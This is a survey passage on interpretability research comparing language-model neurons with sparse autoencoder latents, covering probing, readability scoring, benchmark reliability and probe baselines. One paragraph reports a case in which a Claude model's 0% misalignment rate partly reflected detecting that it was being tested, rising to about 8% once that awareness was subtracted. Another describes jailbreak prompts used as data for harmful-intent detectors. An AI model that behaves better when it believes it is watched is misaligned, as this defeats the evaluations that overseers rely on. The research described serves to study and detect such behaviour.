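Human annotation is too slow for a whole model, so Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) used simple automatic tests in *Neurons in Large Language Models*. They tested Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so each neuron's output is either positive or exactly zero.

Many neurons were never active. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% stayed at zero across more than 20 million tokens of varied text, although they may respond to something too rare to appear in that sample. These dead neurons were all in the first half of the network.

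The early layers also contained token detectors. A neuron qualified if it was active at least 95% of the time when one of its tokens (five at most) appeared, and if those tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activity. This test is much stricter than reading top examples because it counts both the cases the neuron misses and the activity the label doesn't explain. The largest model had 5,351 token detectors, about 0.2% of its neurons. Most responded to variants of a single word.

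Through its output weights, a neuron that detects "weather" promotes "patterns" and "conditions", as the key-value account predicts, but it also unexpectedly suppresses "weather" itself. Over 80% of these detectors suppress the word that activates them. Voita and colleagues think this is how the model removes the current word from the residual stream, which has to end up holding a prediction of the next one.

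Some neurons respond to a token's position, largely regardless of the text. Voita and colleagues found them by calculating the mutual information between position and whether the neuron is active. This is zero if the neuron is equally likely to be active everywhere, and 0.69 (using natural logarithms) if it is always active in the first half of the text and never in the second. Their cut-off of 0.05 was low enough to include a neuron that is active on two thirds of tokens in the first half and one third in the second, but the clearest cases were far above it. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten neurons switch on and off at regular intervals and together cover every position. Neurons like these don't fit the key-value account, since they match no pattern in the text and their output weights don't promote any meaningful set of words.

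The 350-million-parameter OPT model was an exception. It had no dead neurons, and its early neurons were not specialised in the same way. It applies normalisation after each layer instead of before, so this small design choice may affect how easy the neurons are to interpret.

### Neurons that recur across training runs

A neuron that reappears each time a model is trained is less likely to be an accident of one training run. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) used correlations between several networks to identify important neurons. Gurnee and colleagues later applied the idea to their five copies of GPT-2, using 100 million tokens of text.

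For each neuron in one copy, the researchers found the neuron in each other copy whose activations were most correlated with it. With thousands of candidates, some correlations will be high by chance, so they repeated the search after mixing the other copy's neurons together at random, and subtracted the best correlation they found that way from the original one. They called a neuron universal if the average difference was above 0.5, a threshold they admit is arbitrary.

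In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed. The share was 4.16% in GPT-2 Small and 1.26% in a small model from another family, Pythia. Most universal neurons had clear interpretations, and many belonged to recognisable families:

- Some respond to one word or part of a word, mostly in the first two layers. For 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, a neuron responds most to the letter itself and less strongly to tokens that begin with it.
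- Some respond to the previous token, for example if it contains a comma.
- Some respond to grammar, such as plurals or negation.
- Some respond to topics, such as places in Canada or Japan.

In the later layers, almost all universal neurons promoted or suppressed a group of related tokens, such as years. Neurons that promote tokens became more common from about the middle of the network, but suppressing neurons outnumbered them at the end. The suppressing neurons were most active when the next token did belong to their group. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model combines many such neurons, each somewhat unreliable, into a better estimate.

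One neuron in the last layer lowers the model's confidence in its predictions without changing their ranking. Its output weights are large, but they have less direct effect on the logits than those of any other neuron in the model. The neuron acts through the final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by its overall size. It makes the stream larger in a direction that the unembedding matrix ignores, so normalisation shrinks all the logits together. If two tokens have logits of 2 and 0, for example, halving both lowers the first token's probability from 88% to 73%. Researchers have since found such "entropy neurons" in Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. The usual quick check of what a neuron does, multiplying its output weights by the unembedding matrix, would miss them.

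Gurnee and colleagues took the low share of universal neurons as evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does. The result supports this only in part. A neuron can be readable without a close match in four other models, and a feature could recur in every model but be spread over several neurons in each. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) later found that universal neurons appear early in training, that over 80% remain universal from one checkpoint to the next, and that removing them clearly worsens the model's predictions.

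### Sparse probing

The surveys started with neurons and asked what they respond to. In an earlier study, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, had started with a feature and asked which neurons represent it. Their method, sparse probing, trains a classifier that may use at most $k$ neurons from one layer:

$$p(\text{feature present}) = \mathrm{sigmoid}\Big(c + \sum_{j \in S} \beta_j a_j\Big), \qquad |S| \le k$$

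Here $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, $S$ is the chosen set of neurons, and training sets the weights $\beta_j$ and the constant $c$. With $k = 1$, the probe is a threshold on a single neuron.

Choosing $S$ is the hard part, because a layer of Pythia 1B has 8,192 neurons, which gives about 92 billion possible sets of three. The simplest shortcut is to compare each neuron's average activation on examples with and without the feature, and keep the $k$ neurons with the largest differences. Another is to fit a probe on many neurons, drop those with the smallest weights, and refit until only $k$ are left. For small $k$, the researchers also used a method that can find the best set, but they ran it only on 50 preselected neurons and with a time limit. After choosing the neurons, they fitted an ordinary logistic regression on them and measured F1 on new examples.

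They tested more than 100 features in seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The features included languages, programming languages, parts of speech, two-word phrases, and facts about people such as their occupation. The table gives the average F1 over models and features, using the best layer for each:

| Choice of neurons | $k = 1$ | $k = 2$ | $k = 4$ | $k = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
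| Random | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.755 |
| Largest difference in averages | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 |
| Search for the best set | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.902 |

One well-chosen neuron does better than eight random ones, and adding seven more improves the score only modestly. But many neurons carry some information about the feature. Even eight random ones reach 0.755, so a good score doesn't prove that a neuron is dedicated to the feature.

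#### Word pairs in early layers

The results for two-word phrases show that a good score can be misleading. "Social security" means something different from "social" and "security" separately, so a model needs to detect the pair. For each of 21 such phrases, Gurnee and colleagues trained probes on 2,000 passages ending in the phrase and 8,000 ending in a pair that contained only one of the phrase's words. They found many single neurons in the early layers that separated the two groups almost perfectly.

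On a wider range of text, the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in Pythia 70M responds to "prime factors", but in a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on a fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe".

The phrases can still be recovered by combining several neurons. Suppose "social security" activates three neurons at 2 each, for a total of 6. Other phrases activate one of the three at 3 and the other two at 0, for a total of 3. No threshold on one neuron can isolate "social security", but a threshold of 4.5 on the sum can. In Pythia 1B, the researchers found three neurons whose summed activation separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other pair of tokens they observed.

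Word pairs are well suited to superposition. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs, far more than any layer has neurons. Only one pair can end at a given token, so two of these features are never active at once and superposition causes little interference between them. The early layers also had large input weights and strongly negative biases, as a simple model of superposition predicts, though other causes could produce the same pattern.

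#### Context neurons in middle layers

Features that describe a whole passage gave a different result. The researchers averaged each neuron's activation over the passage before fitting the probe, and found single neurons, mostly in the middle layers, that seemed to respond almost only to French text, code in the programming language Go, or patent documents. The Go neuron is active on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages.

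Gurnee and colleagues suggest that such features get their own neurons because they affect the prediction of so many tokens that interference would be harmful. A model also has to build up evidence for them gradually, and a feature with intermediate values is harder to separate from interference than one that is either on or off.

Ablation supports the interpretation. Setting the French neuron in Pythia 70M to zero raised the model's loss on French text by an average of 8% and barely changed its loss on other languages. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, removing one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%, so the larger model depends much less on any one of them. But the French neuron also responds to French names in English text, and many of the code neurons are inactive in comments. The researchers say they cannot rule out that the neurons also respond to rare features.

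The split between early and middle layers isn't absolute either. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) describes neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small that depend on the surrounding text, including one that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English.

#### What a probe can miss

Like other probes, a sparse probe starts from a labelled feature, and the result depends heavily on the negative examples, which lack that feature. In a search for a neuron for politicians, the probe may pick a neuron for politics in general if the negative examples are all names of other people, or a neuron for people if they are random words. One neuron scored above 0.95 for detecting titles of scientific papers, but titles accounted for less than half of its activity. Most of the rest was on section headings, which were too rare among the random negative examples to lower the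 score.

If a probe needs several neurons to detect a feature, the feature may be in superposition, or it may be a combination of simpler features. A probe for living female footballers, for example, might need three neurons because the model has separate ones for being alive, being female and playing football. For some features, no small set of neurons was enough. A probe for false statements kept improving until it used about 1,024 neurons, when it was 90% accurate.

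A neuron can predict a feature even if the model doesn't depend on that neuron. The researchers found neurons that indicated a person's gender or occupation, but removing them one at a time barely changed the model's answers about those facts. Other neurons may carry the same information, or the model may have computed the fact earlier.

### Neurons on tests built for SAEs

After 2023, interest moved to SAEs, and few studies systematically checked whether SAE latents were better than the model's own neurons. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* by running MLP neurons through SAEBench, a set of tests designed for SAEs that includes a form of sparse probing. Each neuron in Gemma and Llama multiplies two readings of its input instead of applying GELU to one, but it still has its own output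 weights, so the same approach works.

The table compares neurons in one middle layer of each model with SAEs trained on that layer's output. The last row uses neurons from an untrained model with random weights.

| Units | Probing score, Gemma 2 2B | Probing score, Llama 3.1 8B | Absorption, Gemma 2 2B | Absorption, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 0.846 | 0.879 | 0.087 | 0.097 |
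| Neurons | 0.827 | 0.876 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Neurons, untrained model | 0.798 | 0.837 | 0.007 | 0.002 |

On probing, the SAE has a small advantage over neurons in Gemma and almost none in Llama. Neurons also show practically no absorption. But the untrained model does nearly as well on both measures, so these results are weak evidence about whether the units represent features the model learned. The scores do show that researchers need to compare SAE latents with neurons before attributing a good result to the SAE.

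## How readable people and models find neurons and latents

A high probing score doesn't show that anyone could tell what a unit represents by looking at it. To measure readability more directly, researchers have people or language models describe each unit, then check the descriptions. The first such studies found SAE latents far more readable than neurons, but a later one found the two about equally readable.

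### Scoring a description

The usual method comes from OpenAI, which used GPT-4 in May 2023 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. It has three steps:

1. An explainer model reads passages that activate the neuron, with the activation shown for each token, and writes a short description.
2. A judge model reads the description and some new passages, without their activations, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token. This step is called simulation.
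3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

OpenAI published descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in the model. GPT-4's descriptions were worse than human-written ones, although Cunningham and colleagues call the two very close. Scores rose when GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples and revised its description after seeing how the neuron responded to them. A low score can therefore mean either that the neuron has no simple meaning or that the explainer stopped too early. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) extends this approach with agents that test competing descriptions on prompts designed to tell them apart. The agents improved on one-shot descriptions for Gemma 2 models and for neurons in weight-sparse transformers.

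A good score is also limited because it concerns only what activates a neuron, not its effects. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested GPT-4's most confident descriptions by intervening on the neurons and found little or no causal effect of the kind described.

The score also depends on which passages the judge sees. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 8 on years and 4 on cooking terms, and its description is "years". The judge predicts 10 for every year and 0 for everything else. On a test with two years and four tokens that leave the neuron inactive, the correlation is 1. On a test with one year, three cooking terms and two inactive tokens, it drops to 0.76. Researchers commonly mix the most strongly activating passages with random ones. Random text rarely activates a sparse unit, so these tests are closer to the first example and can miss a second meaning.

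Simulation is also expensive, because the judge has to predict a number for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) replaced it with yes-or-no questions. In detection, the judge decides which passages activate the unit. In fuzzing, the judge decides whether the tokens marked in each passage are the ones that activate the unit. Both cost less than a fifth as much as simulation with the same judge. On 81 descriptions, fuzzing agreed best with human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

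Detection and fuzzing catch different mistakes. One latent's description, "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing because the judge could recognise a marked "is" as the right sort of word. It scored only 0.43 on detection because almost any passage contains such a verb.

### The early lead for latents

Bricken and colleagues designed their human ratings to reveal when a unit had more than one meaning. They divided each unit's activation range into 11 equal intervals and sampled passages from every interval, not just the highest. One author then rated the intervals without knowing which units were neurons and which were latents. The rubric gave up to 14 points for the rater's confidence, how specific the interpretation was, and how well it fitted both the activating tokens and the tokens that the unit promotes.

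The rater scored 412 intervals from 162 units. The median score for neurons was 0, which meant the rater couldn't form a hypothesis. The median for latents was 12, and the researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

Latents also did better in automated tests. Anthropic's model Claude wrote a description of each unit and used it to make 540 predictions of the unit's activation, again on passages from across the activation range. The predictions were significantly better for latents than for neurons. In another test, Claude used the description to judge whether the unit promotes a given token. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. This second result is useful evidence because SAE training has no access to the model's output, so a description based on what activates a latent would not automatically predict which tokens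 it promotes.

The comparison had weaknesses, but they are probably too small to explain such a large gap. The only rater was also an author. The researchers excluded 460 of the 4,096 latents that never or almost never activated, and they say elsewhere that almost none of the very rare latents are interpretable. Including them would add low scores for about 11% of the latents, but the median latent would still score well above the median neuron. The latents also weren't perfectly specific. Arabic script made up 98% of the tokens that strongly activated one latent, but only 25% of those that barely activated it.

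A more serious limit is that the model had only one layer and 512 neurons. A network that small has to fit many features into few neurons, so its neurons may be unusually hard to interpret.

Cunningham and colleagues applied OpenAI's method to larger models, mainly Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. In their main comparison, they scored 150 units of each kind from the residual stream: SAE latents, random directions, the stream's own coordinates, and directions from two older methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA finds the directions along which the activations vary most, and ICA looks for directions whose activations are statistically independent. SAE latents scored far higher than the others in the early layers. By layer 4 they scored about the same as ICA directions, and in the last layer they had hardly any advantage.

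The paper reports that its latents are more interpretable than neurons, but the "neurons" in this comparison are coordinates of the residual stream, which are a weak baseline. The result shows that an SAE finds better directions than PCA does, but it is much weaker evidence about how latents compare with MLP neurons.

Paulo and colleagues compared latents with MLP neurons in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The neurons' activations are rarely exactly zero, which makes it hard to tell when a neuron is active, so they counted a neuron as active only if it was among the 32 (or 256) most active neurons on a given token. Each test used 100 passages that activated the latent or neuron, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that didn't. The table gives median scores. Random descriptions scored 0.51 on both tests.

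| Units | Fuzzing, Gemma 2 9B | Detection, Gemma 2 9B | Fuzzing, Llama 3.1 8B | Detection, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latents, residual stream | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Latents, MLP output | – | – | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Neurons, top 32 per token | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Neurons, top 256 per token | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

The stricter cut-off raised the neurons' scores slightly, but in Llama they were still barely above chance. Unlike Cunningham and colleagues' result, this one can't be explained by a weak baseline.

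Some of the low scores may come from describing units only by their inputs. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in a late layer of Gemma that makes the model produce words about reputation. The passages that activate it have no simple pattern, and its detection score was only 0.6. They also had a model describe latents by how increasing their activation changes the output. On average, latents with low fuzzing scores were slightly easier to describe this way than latents with high ones. The same approach might help describe neurons near the output, such as the "an" neuron in GPT-2 Large, but the neuron scores in the table come only from inputs.

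### Neurons on SAEBench

Ye and colleagues tested MLP neurons with SAEBench, a test suite that includes an automated readability test. An explainer describes the unit, and a judge then labels 14 passages as active or inactive. Most of the passages are inactive, so a judge that always answered "inactive" would be right more than half the time. The scores are therefore not comparable with those of Paulo and colleagues.

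Ye and colleagues scored the neurons twice, first using every neuron's activation unchanged, and then keeping only the ten largest activations on each token and setting the rest to zero. The table shows the results for one middle layer of each model, along with the share of the variation in the layer's output that the units can reproduce.

| Units | Readability, Gemma 2 2B | Readability, Llama 3.1 8B | Variance explained, Gemma 2 2B | Variance explained, Llama 3.1 8B |
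|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 0.782 | 0.817 | 0.699 | 0.594 |
| Transcoder latents | 0.790 | – | 0.637 | – |
| All neurons | 0.710 | 0.751 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Ten largest neurons per token | 0.772 | 0.807 | 0.160 | 0.238 |

With the cut-off, neurons scored within 0.01 of SAE latents in both models. But the ten neurons that remain on each token reproduce only 16% of the variation in Gemma and 24% in Llama, whereas the SAEs reproduce well over half. The SAEs also use far more units, with about 100 latents active on a typical token. The cut-off therefore makes neurons more readable but loses most of the layer's variation. This loss matters mainly to researchers who want to account for the whole layer rather than find one readable unit.

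SAEBench also tests how cleanly units separate related properties. One test, spurious correlation removal (SCR), starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse two properties, such as profession and gender when every doctor in its training data was a man. The test then removes the units most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. SAE latents scored 0.170 in Gemma and 0.219 in Llama, compared with 0.041 and 0.048 for neurons.

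Another test, RAVEL, checks whether editing units can change one fact about an entity, such as the country a city is in, without changing others. Editing either neurons or latents left the other facts unchanged over 95% of the time, but this means little because the intended change worked in about 1% of cases or fewer. The low success rate is probably due in part to editing a single MLP layer, which supplies only a small part of what the model has stored about a city. An SAE trained on the residual stream of the same Gemma model scored 0.655 for making the intended change.

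#### GPT-2 and Pythia

Ye and colleagues also tested every layer of GPT-2 Small and Pythia-70M, using existing SAEs trained on the MLP outputs and, for GPT-2, Dunefsky and colleagues' transcoders. They show the results for each model only in charts. In the text, they report that neurons and latents scored in a similar range overall, with latents slightly but consistently more readable.

They report readability scores for neurons in seven Pythia models but don't compare them with SAEs. Readability was 0.727 in Pythia-70M, which has 2,048 neurons per layer, and 0.693 in the 12-billion-parameter model, which has ten times as many. This is the opposite of what one might expect, because wider layers should have less need for superposition.

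The cut-off, which keeps only the ten largest activations, also helped less in the Pythia models than in Gemma and Llama, where it raised the score by about 0.06. It raised the score from 0.727 to 0.766 in Pythia-70M but changed it by less than 0.01 in the six larger Pythia models. This may be because Pythia's neurons use GELU, which gives a positive activation only when the input is positive. The neurons in Gemma and Llama multiply two readings, so they can take small positive values on many irrelevant tokens, and the cut-off removes these values. GPT-2 also uses GELU, so the cut-off might not help much there.

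#### A person reads 200 units

Automated judges might miss differences that a person would notice. One of the authors therefore looked at 50 randomly chosen units of each kind from the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, without knowing where each unit came from. For each one, the rater read the ten passages with the highest activations and decided whether the unit followed a superficial pattern (such as a particular word), followed a broader concept, or had no clear pattern:

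| Units | Superficial | Conceptual | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Neurons with the cut-off | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| SAE latents | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder latents | 16 | 11 | 23 |

Neurons and SAE latents were about equally readable, but mainly because the rater could make sense of so few of either. Only 15 of the 50 SAE latents had a clear pattern, whereas latents in Bricken and colleagues' study had a median score of 12 out of 14. The two studies therefore disagree about latents at least as much as about neurons. Bricken and colleagues' rater could also see which tokens each unit promotes, and their model was far simpler.

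The transcoder had 27 readable latents, compared with 14 readable neurons. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large in samples of 50. Most of the gap came from superficial patterns, so the gap doesn't show that transcoders are better at finding concepts.

The rater also guessed which of the four groups each unit came from. The rater was right for 86% of the unmodified neurons, but only because their activations tended to be small and highly variable. For the other three groups, the rater was right 13% to 28% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

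### Latents without a matching neuron

Similar scores could mean that both methods find the same features. To check this, Ye and colleagues compared the direction that each transcoder latent writes to the residual stream with the output weights of every neuron in the same layer. They counted a pair as aligned if the cosine similarity was above 0.9, and a unit as unaligned if its best match was below 0.3. When they read the passages for sample pairs, the two units had the same meaning in more than 60% of the pairs above 0.9 and in almost none of the pairs below 0.3.

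Of the 16,384 latents, 10,835 (66%) were unaligned with any neuron, while 3,780 of the 9,216 neurons (41%) were unaligned with any latent. Only 527 pairs were aligned. The two methods therefore give largely different lists of units, even though their average scores are similar.

The aligned units were the easiest to read. The researchers inspected 50 of them and found a clear pattern in 23, compared with 9 of 50 neurons that had no matching latent. The transcoder seems to have kept several of the layer's most readable neurons and replaced many of the others. At least 14 of its unaligned latents followed a concept, so it also finds readable units that a search through single neurons would miss.

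Ye and colleagues offer two explanations for the unaligned latents. The transcoder may have split mixed neurons into simpler features, or it may have produced features that the layer doesn't have. They support the second explanation with a finding that SAEs produce readable latents even for models with random weights.

The low cosines are consistent with both explanations. If a latent's direction is an equal mixture of $n$ perpendicular unit vectors, its cosine similarity with each of them is $1/\sqrt{n}$. For 12 neurons this is 0.29, so a latent that combined 12 neurons equally would count as unaligned. If the layer stores features in superposition, many correct latents should look like this. Deciding between the two explanations would take evidence that the model uses those combinations.

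### Why the results disagree

Paulo et al. and Ye et al. both tested Llama 3.1 8B with SAEs trained on MLP outputs, so differences between the models don't explain why their results disagree. Paulo et al. found that neurons scored close to chance and latents scored far above it, while Ye et al. found that neurons with a cut-off scored nearly the same as latents.

One study used a cut-off of 32 or more neurons per token, and the other used ten. A stricter cut-off leaves only the neuron's stronger activations, which are usually the easiest to explain. But in Paulo and colleagues' results, going from 256 neurons to 32 added just 0.01 in Llama, so going from 32 to ten is unlikely to close the whole gap.

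The choice of passages is likely to matter more. SAEBench gives its explainer a unit's top activations and its judge only a few activating passages. Paulo and colleagues tested descriptions on passages from the whole activation range, which are more likely to include a polysemantic neuron's other meanings. They found that even a latent's description can miss some of its meanings. One latent responds to "buffer", "buff" and the television character Buffy. A description based on its top passages mentioned only buffers and scored 0.80 on fuzzing, while one based on the whole range included the other words and scored 0.95.

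Descriptions written from the whole range scored slightly higher on average, by 0.03 to 0.04 on fuzzing, but the wider range doesn't always help. For a latent about food, the description from the whole range was so vague that it scored 0.57, while the one from the top passages scored 0.89. Testing descriptions on the whole range is a more important safeguard than writing them from it, because it penalises descriptions that are too narrow, however they were produced.

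#### How much of a gap is noise

Ye and colleagues conclude that there is no substantial difference between neurons and latents partly because the gaps are much smaller than the error ranges they report, which are around ±0.25 for readability. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured the noise directly by running each SAEBench test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. The readability scores had a standard deviation $s$ of only 0.004. For two units or SAEs scored once each, the smallest difference that one can trust at the 95% level is

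$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 0.016$$

where $\sqrt{2}$ allows for noise in both scores, and 2.78 is the usual multiplier when $s$ comes from five runs. The much wider range in Ye and colleagues' results probably reflects how much individual units differ, which says little about how precisely the test measures their average.

By this standard, the readability gap between latents and unmodified neurons is real, at 0.072 in Gemma and 0.066 in Llama. With the cut-off, the gap is 0.010 in both models, which is too small to count. The threshold is only a rough guide here, because Chanin measured it on a residual stream SAE, and noise varies by up to a factor of two between SAEs. For an SAE on GPT-2 Small's residual stream, the standard deviation was 0.003, giving a threshold of about 0.012. That SAE scored a high 0.868 for readability, but Chanin didn't test GPT-2's neurons.

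A test can also give consistent results and still measure the wrong thing. Chanin checked this with artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, which allowed a comparison of 35 trained SAEs with a perfect one. SCR, the bias-removal test, ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the trained ones. Its scores also fell as some SAEs for Gemma received more training. A related test, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), had similar faults, and Chanin recommends against using either. In Ye and colleagues' results, latents had their largest advantage over neurons on SCR, so that advantage is weak evidence.

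Chanin couldn't check the readability test in this way, because artificial features have no meaning that a model could put into words. The test was too coarse to distinguish four slightly different versions of the same SAE design. It also leaves out the decoder, which is half of the SAE. When Chanin shuffled the decoder so that each latent wrote another latent's direction, the readability score stayed at 0.790, although the SAE could no longer be used to make targeted edits to the model's facts. A description can therefore be accurate about what activates a latent but unrelated to the direction the latent writes.

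## Concepts named in advance and concepts nobody had named

Training an SAE is worthwhile if its readable latents help researchers do something better than they could without them. Detecting a concept is the easiest task to score. Researchers collect labelled examples and check whether latents identify the concept better than an ordinary probe trained on the same activations. So far, latents have mostly done worse. Defenders of SAEs reply that the method is meant for finding concepts that nobody thought to label, which is harder to test.

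### Latents against ordinary probes

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, whether a headline ran on the front page, or whether a tweet is happy. They ran each text through Gemma 2 9B and recorded the activation vector at the last token in layer 20.

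The baselines were five kinds of classifier trained directly on that vector, from logistic regression to a small neural network. For the SAE probes, the researchers passed the vector through a public SAE and kept the latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128. They then fitted a logistic regression to those latents. Gurnee and colleagues had also used the difference in average activation to choose neurons for sparse probing.

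Kantamneni and colleagues scored each classifier by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. To imitate someone choosing a tool, they picked the method with the best AUC on validation data for each task, then recorded its AUC on separate test data. They did this once with only the baselines and again with SAE probes added.

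Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on both the validation and test sets, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 on validation and 0.88 on test. Someone who chooses between them by validation score picks the SAE probe and scores 0.02 lower on test than with logistic regression. Choosing by test score would avoid this loss, and adding any other method could then never lower the test score.

With up to 1,024 training examples per task, an SAE probe scored best in validation on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. This was not very surprising, since ordinary probes already work well with plenty of balanced data. The researchers expected SAEs to help more under difficult conditions, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful latents is less able to fit noise. They tried as few as two training examples, classes as uneven as 5% to 95%, and training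 sets with up to half the labels flipped at random. SAE probes gave no average improvement in any of these conditions.

They also did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences and then in French translations. A single latent for mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent responded most to the English version and not at all to the French one. Its label was reasonable but broader than what the latent detected.

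The measured advantage of SAE probes depends on the baseline. Researchers at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that use each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, and the SAE probes' win rate against last-token baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. When they added a baseline that also used the whole text, by learning how much weight to give each token, the win rate fell to 8.7%.

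### Google DeepMind's test

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, published similar results in March 2025 on detecting prompts in which the user wants help with something harmful. Two of them, Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also worked on the 113-task study, so the two sets of results aren't fully independent.

Generalisation was the difficult part. The training data included several jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals), and the test data used different ones. Both sets also included harmless prompts that looked harmful. For example, some training prompts asked the model to count the words in a dangerous request, and some test prompts asked it to repeat one in capitals. A probe that had only learned to spot alarming words would fail on these prompts.

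Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. No single latent could fit even the training data. About 20 latents together could fit it and also worked on new examples of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the shifted test. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of each vector, which uses every active latent. These probes, too, did significantly worse on the shifted test than probes on the original vector. The SAE had therefore discarded some of the information the probe needed, so the limit of 20 latents was not the only cause of the failure.

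### What the laboratories did next

Smith and colleagues announced that their team would give SAE research a lower priority, partly because of the probing results. Other groups had also found that SAEs did worse than simpler methods at steering models and at removing dangerous knowledge from them, and problems such as absorption were accumulating. The team reasoned that if SAEs were a great advance, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they outperform other methods. They still expected SAEs to help debug puzzling behaviour.

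In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* extended this change to the team's whole programme. The team stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, and now judges methods by measurable tasks and tries the simplest ones first. In one of its examples, Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had found a misalignment rate of 0%, partly because the model detected that it was being tested. Subtracting a direction for this awareness from the model's activations raised the rate to roughly 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

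Google DeepMind still released Gemma Scope 2, its large collection of SAEs and transcoders, the same month. The release is compatible with the change, because a team can reasonably supply a tool to others after it stops trying to improve it.

Anthropic changed direction later, for somewhat different reasons. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the company's team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, but over the past year has moved towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include recent incidents that need investigating, and newer models that can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. These reasons concern urgency and are little evidence about whether SAEs work. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 included a new kind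 of SAE and described SAEs as a valuable tool.

### Does discovery answer the negative results?

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025), the best-known defence of SAEs, accepts that they lose to probes. It points out that in every task where SAEs did badly, the researcher supplied the concept at the start, while the tasks where they did well involved finding concepts. Researchers can't train a probe for harmful intent until someone has thought of that concept, but they can search the list of candidate concepts that an SAE produces.

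They also explain why a latent can be a poor detector of a concept but still suggest a useful hypothesis. Suppose a latent responds to only 60% of the headlines about protests. It misses too many to be a good detector, but it can still draw a researcher's attention to the possibility that protests affect how many people click on a headline. The researcher can then label the headlines some other way and test the idea.

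Peng and colleagues suggest that the detection failures occur because an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original vector. Google DeepMind's probes on reconstructions support this. But lost information can't be the whole explanation, because a better set of units can help a classifier trained on very few examples even if some information is missing. Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAEs provide this benefit and found that they did not.

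The distinction accounts for the pattern of results fairly well. It is weaker evidence that SAEs are good at discovery, a claim Peng and colleagues support mainly with two examples. In the first, researchers trained SAEs on numerical representations of whole texts, selected latents that predicted an outcome such as clicks on a headline, and had a language model describe them. This produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than topic models or prompting a language model did, and human raters found them more helpful. The comparison with baselines is useful, but the same five researchers wrote both the study and the defence of SAEs. The study also concerns patterns in text, which a latent could reveal without revealing how a language model works.

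The second example is Anthropic's work on how a language model plans a rhyme. The model wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and second in "rabbit". A unit for "rabbit" was already active before the second line began, and interventions confirmed that the model was planning ahead. This finding depended on a precise unit, since a unit for animals in general couldn't have shown it. But the units came from a transcoder rather than an SAE, and Peng and colleagues cite no attempt to find the same planning using neurons.

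Kantamneni and colleagues did test discovery a little, by using latents to look for faults in their datasets:

- In a dataset of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical, one latent kept responding to sentences with the label "grammatical" that were plainly not. Three language models then judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels.
- In a dataset of human and AI-written text, a latent that mostly responds to full stops had an AUC of 0.82. The AI text was more likely to end in a full stop, so a classifier could do well without learning anything about style.

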